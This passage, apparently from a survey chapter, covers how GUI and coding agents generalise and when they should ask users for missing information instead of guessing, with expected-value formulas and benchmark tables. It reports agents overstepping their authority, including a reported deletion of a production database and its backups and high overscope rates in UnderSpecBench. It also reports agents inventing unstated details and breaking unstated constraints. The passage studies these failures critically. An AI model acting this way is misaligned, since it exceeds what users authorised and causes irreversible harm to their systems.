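A model that has learned to connect goals with operations should do better in other programs too, not just find Protect Sheet in Calc. OS-Genesis provides some evidence of this. Sun and colleagues encountered only 20 of AndroidControl's 833 apps while generating their data, yet when given only the goal, their models scored 5 to 12 points higher than models trained on invented tasks.

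Other evidence of transfer is weaker. *SEE* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on unseen screens, but a new screen may belong to a familiar app. T2T's model gained 6.7 points on apps that AndroidControl labels "unseen" because they are absent from its own training set. T2T did not use that training set, however, and some of the apps could appear in the tutorial videos.

HyMobileAgent trained in AndroidWorld during reinforcement learning, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it would handle new software. The Hy Vision Team also tested models on 150 tasks in Chinese apps on real phones. UI-Venus 1.5 and MAI-UI-8B in this table are specialised GUI models.

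| Model | AndroidWorld | Chinese apps on real phones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 70.7% | 40.7% |
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | 42.0% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 | 77.6% | 9.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 12.3% |

The two general-purpose models lost 28 and 30 points, while the specialised models UI-Venus and MAI-UI lost 68 and 58. Real phones are slower and less predictable than simulated ones, but all the models faced the same conditions, so the specialised models probably lost more because much of what they had learned applied only to the apps and tasks in their training. HyMobileAgent lost 41 points even though its training had included popular Android apps and mini-programs from the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and a third of the test's tasks use mini-programs.

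## When should an agent ask instead of inferring?

When only the user has a piece of information, such as the office's usual password, the agent must ask or guess. Even when it can infer an answer, the inference may be too uncertain to act on. Whether to ask depends on how likely the best guess is to be right, how much damage a wrong action would do, and how much trouble the question would cause the user.

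### A simple rule

Let the agent's best guess be right with probability p. A success is worth 1, a wrong action costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c, all in the same units. The expected values are:

Act now: p − (1 − p)L

Ask first: 1 − c

Asking is better when the second value is larger, which gives:

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

The first factor is the chance of a mistake. The second is what a mistake costs, counting both the lost success and the damage.

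In the budget example, the posterior for locking the totals was 0.78. If a wrong guess did no harm, the agent should ask when asking would lose less than 22 percent of the finished task's value. If a wrong guess did harm equal to four times that value (L = 4), asking would be better than guessing as long as it lost less than 110 percent. Guessing would then be worth −10 percent of the task's value, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent should ask if asking would lose less than the task's full value and otherwise leave the task alone.

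*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and harms of each.

The rule assumes that an answer guarantees success. If the agent succeeds with probability r after asking and p without asking, the condition becomes c < (r − p)(1 + L). With r at 0.90, the two thresholds fall to 0.12 and 0.60. Users can give answers that do not help. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where simulated users with different personas answered agents' questions, 9 percent of the answers conflicted with the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four personas named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. All four attempts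 failed.

The agent also needs an accurate value for p, and the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances. For L = 4, an agent that believed its guess was 95 percent likely to be right, when the true figure was 78 percent, would set the threshold at 0.25 instead of 1.10. The value of c also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task.

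### When the agent can look up the answer

Suppose asking the user carries a penalty of c, while searching for the answer carries a penalty of s and succeeds with probability q. If the agent searches first and asks only if the search fails, the average penalty is s + (1 − q)c. This is lower than the penalty for asking at once when s < qc. If c is 0.10 and s is 0.01, the agent should search first whenever it has more than a one in ten chance of finding the answer. In the budget example, it should read the note beside the approved spending limits before asking who may change them. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly instructs the model that writes the questions not to ask for data that tools can retrieve.

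A question is worthless if every possible answer would lead to the same action. The agent has no reason to ask which colleague damaged the totals, because it would protect the sheet in the same way whoever it was. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a general formula that covers such cases:

Value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

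The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each possible question from that question's value. It then asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive. A single question that settles everything has a value of (1 − p)(1 + L) before the penalty, as above. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar comparison. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on problems for which a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

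To apply the formula, Dong and colleagues have a language model assign probabilities to the user's possible intentions, predict the answers to multiple-choice questions, and revise the probabilities after each predicted answer. They tested this method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with different penalties for asking a question. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold that the researchers had to tune for each task and penalty.

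A fixed confidence threshold does not account for the stakes. The experiment made the stakes explicit by awarding 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correctly guessed animal, but an agent working on somebody's budget has to estimate them itself.

### How much do questions recover?

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much agents lose when a long task lacks information, and how much they recover by asking. They started from tasks in three existing benchmarks of office work, software repair and tool use:

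1. A language model identified removable pieces of each instruction. These concerned the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) or the context (such as which team "the team" is). It rated how essential and how guessable each piece was.
2. The system deleted one or two pieces.
3. Agents attempted each version several times. The researchers called a version *outcome-critical* if the agents always failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably filled the gap themselves.

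The final set has 285 versions: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Agents could ask a simulated user questions, but the user answered only about the deleted pieces. The table covers the 100 versions based on MCP-Atlas, the test of choosing among visible tools. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
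|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models start at 100 percent because the researchers kept only tasks that all three had solved. Asking recovered between 43 and 67 percent of what each model had lost.

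The results depended heavily on which type of information was deleted. When it was context, Opus 4.5 still solved 92 percent of the tasks and gained nothing by asking. For the other types, it solved 37 to 42 percent, and asking added 31 to 43 percentage points. The percentages suggest that only about a dozen task versions had context deleted, but the results fit the distinction between what an agent can infer and what only the user knows.

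Pu and colleagues also varied how burdensome a question would seem by changing the description of the user in Sonnet 4.5's prompt. The agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, but only 124 when it described a busy executive. Being able to ask raised the average partial score by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive.

As a rough estimate from these figures, each question added the equivalent of about 0.40 completed tasks with the executive, while the 142 extra questions for the supervisor added about 0.19 each. If mistakes do no further damage, those extra questions are worthwhile only if the burden of each on the user is less than about a fifth of the value of a completed task.

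### Inventing what the user did not say

Agents that operate phones often invent a missing detail instead of asking for it. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to find the driving distance from the user's home town to Tianjin. The agent entered Shanghai as the starting point without asking the user, and reported the wrong distance.

MobileWorld has 45 tasks that require the agent to ask the user a question. Annotators wrote a clear request, deleted an essential detail, and checked that the phone did not contain it. The agent can get the detail by asking a simulated user. GPT-5 asked an average of 1.11 questions per task and completed 62.2 percent of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet asked 0.76 and completed 37.8 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro asked 0.36 and completed 24.4 percent. Gemini was the best of the three on tasks that needed no questions, so its low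 score here probably reflects how seldom it asked. The agents in AmbiBench also seldom asked, even when a simulated user was available. Asking is not enough, though, since Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS asked more often than GPT-5 on MobileWorld, 1.22 times per task, and completed 32.4 percent.

An agent can also get the right result by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reports a review of 23 tasks in which a model called Terra selected the right item. In 20 of them, the request still had at least two readings that called for different choices when Terra made its selection. An agent that guesses correctly in a test may also guess when a mistake would have serious consequences.

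### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent infers too confidently when it acts on a wish it has attributed to the user and goes beyond what the user authorised. In the budget example, an agent might decide that careless colleagues should lose all access to the file. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups.

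*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident and introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that tests for such mistakes in DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running. The benchmark has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Within each family, the software environment and the correct action stay the same across 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of potential damage.

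A program compares the environment before and after each run. It records a *wrong target* if the agent acted on something other than the intended object, such as by deleting the wrong branch. It records *overscope* if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, such as a command that deletes other branches along with the right one. One run can contain both errors, and the table counts either as overstepping.

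| Agent software and model | Correct and within bounds | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

Most of the remaining runs ended with a plan, a dry run or no useful result. Agents overstepped in between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted.

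DeepSeek-v4 had the most correct results and the most oversteps, so whether it is the best agent depends on L, the harm of an overstep relative to the value of a success. Its success rate was 15.4 points higher than that of Haiku in Claude Code, but its overstep rate was 19.3 points higher. Haiku is therefore the better choice if L is above about 0.8, even if the questions it asks have no value.

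Unclear targets reduced accuracy the most. The share of actions that were correct fell from 67.9 percent when the target was fully specified to 8.6 percent when it was most ambiguous. The same change in clarity about the action lowered the share only from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. The low figure for ambiguous targets is partly due to the test's design, because a phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects and the agent can be right only by luck. More worryingly, agents still acted in 59.5 percent of runs with the most ambiguous targets, down only from 70.9 percent.

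Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or production systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 percent). Under the rule, a larger L should make an agent much more willing to ask. Ji and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models with all confirmation steps switched off, so the rates do not predict how often accidents happen in supervised work.

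The software around the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask.

### Rules the user forgot to mention

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect more systematically. It combined five models with four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model's context and run its tools. Each combination attempted 48 tasks with a full instruction and six weaker versions, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and obeyed the constraints in the full instruction.

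Nobody answered the agents' questions. The last column estimates how the agents would have performed if they had received answers. For each run in which an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result with the same system's average under the full instruction.

| Instruction | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
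| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal gives the agent a reason to ask because it stops the work. Agents can keep working when a constraint is missing, so they finished the task and broke the rule. They could not have discovered some of these rules, as with AmbiBench's hidden drink orders, but a careful agent should still hesitate before some of the prohibited actions, such as reading stored credentials. The ambiguous version is fairer because it leaves some trace of the rule, and agents still broke the rule in more than half of the runs.

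The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest average success over the six weaker versions. A run counted as unfinished if the agent stopped to ask, so some appropriate questions lowered these averages. With weaker instructions, agents asked questions in 26.6 percent of runs on the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent on the other three harnesses. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one model's average success by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1, so developers need to test each combination of model and harness.

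### Needless questions

An agent that asks about everything would avoid many of these mistakes but be tiresome to use. Horvitz warned designers in 1999 against bothering users needlessly, and recent agents still ask many questions that do not help. Of 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent one the user had already stated, and 23 percent no requirement at all. Some of the 53 percent may have been legitimate confirmations, since some users asked to review an action first.

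The same agents also asked too little. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other agent asked in more than 5 percent. So an agent can ask too rarely overall and still waste most of the questions it does ask.

A test needs enough clear requests to detect needless questions. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3, an early benchmark in which a model judges whether a request is vague and then asks a person for the missing details. One vague request, "Locate the best yoga class in my city", leaves out the city and the meaning of "best". The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-Interact, on simulated conversations. It judged vagueness correctly for 85.2 percent of the requests, compared with 82.4 percent for GPT-4, and asked about 72 percent of the most important missing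 details.

But 95 of the 108 requests in IN3's original test set were vague, so a program that called every request vague would have scored 88.0 percent, higher than either model. A newer system, *CLEAT* (2026), reports 83.95 percent on IN3, which is also below what that program would score on the original test set. IN3 is more useful for checking what a model asks about than for deciding whether it should ask. Its models also ask before they have seen any software, so they may ask for a city that is already stored on the phone.

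### Pausing for the user's choice

Some choices belong to the user even when an agent could make a reasonable one. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with blind and low-vision people, who may not see the alternatives that an agent passes over. In a one-week field study, four participants gave a web agent 638 requests. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks, but in 182 of them it did not offer the user a choice that the user should have made. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap flavours without mentioning the rest. Participants interviewed about a sample of the tasks had been unaware of the alternatives in 95 percent of these cases.

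The researchers built Morae to pause at these points. At every step, it does the following:

1. It carries out any action needed to reveal the user's options, such as sorting products by price.
2. It writes questions for itself about whether several options fit or the request leaves something open, and answers them from the request, the screen and its earlier actions.
3. If it finds an ambiguity, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to decide. If not, it looks further.
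4. It then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

On 256 tasks, about 60 percent of Morae's pauses were correct, and it made about 70 percent of the pauses it should have made. It succeeded on 65.6 percent of the tasks that required a pause, compared with 50.8 percent for OpenAI's Operator agent. On tasks that required no pause, it succeeded on 44.8 percent, compared with Operator's 55.5 percent. Its overall lead was only 2.1 points, so whether the pauses improve the overall success rate depends on how often a user's requests contain a real choice.

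Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a simpler agent. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences when using Morae. They also took longer with Morae, an average of 129 seconds compared with 87, but all ten preferred it, so the extra time seems to have been acceptable. The study was small, and its tasks came from the researchers' test set. One participant was comfortable letting the agent continue alone but thought others might want more pauses, and suggested making this a setting.

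### Which gaps call for a question?

The four gaps call for different treatment because they differ in who has the answer.

| Gap | What the agent should usually do | When a question is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural gap | Look up the steps or explore the program | Rarely, since the user may not know the steps either |
| Concept gap | Infer or retrieve the concept | When the possible concepts would produce different outcomes |
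| Unstated requirement | Inspect the document and the software | When the evidence is unclear and a mistake would be costly |
| Missing information | Ask before the action that depends on it | Almost always, unless any choice would do |

The calculation by Dong and colleagues is most useful for concept gaps and unstated requirements, where the agent can make a reasonable guess and must decide whether to trust it. Morae's pauses and the questions in MobileWorld and IN3 are suited to cases of missing information.

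For a concept gap, the agent should ask about the outcome without using the program's vocabulary. For example, it could ask "Should your colleagues still be able to enter their spending?" rather than "Do you want sheet protection?", which doesn't help a user who has never heard of the feature.

An agent can also reduce L instead of asking. Horvitz recommended "doing less", but doing it correctly, when a system is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week. For the budget, an agent could protect the sheet without a password and tell the user what it had locked. If the guess is wrong, the user can turn off the protection and explain the problem, much as the simulated user did in the OSWorld retries. The user cannot undo an agent's deletion of a production database and its backups.
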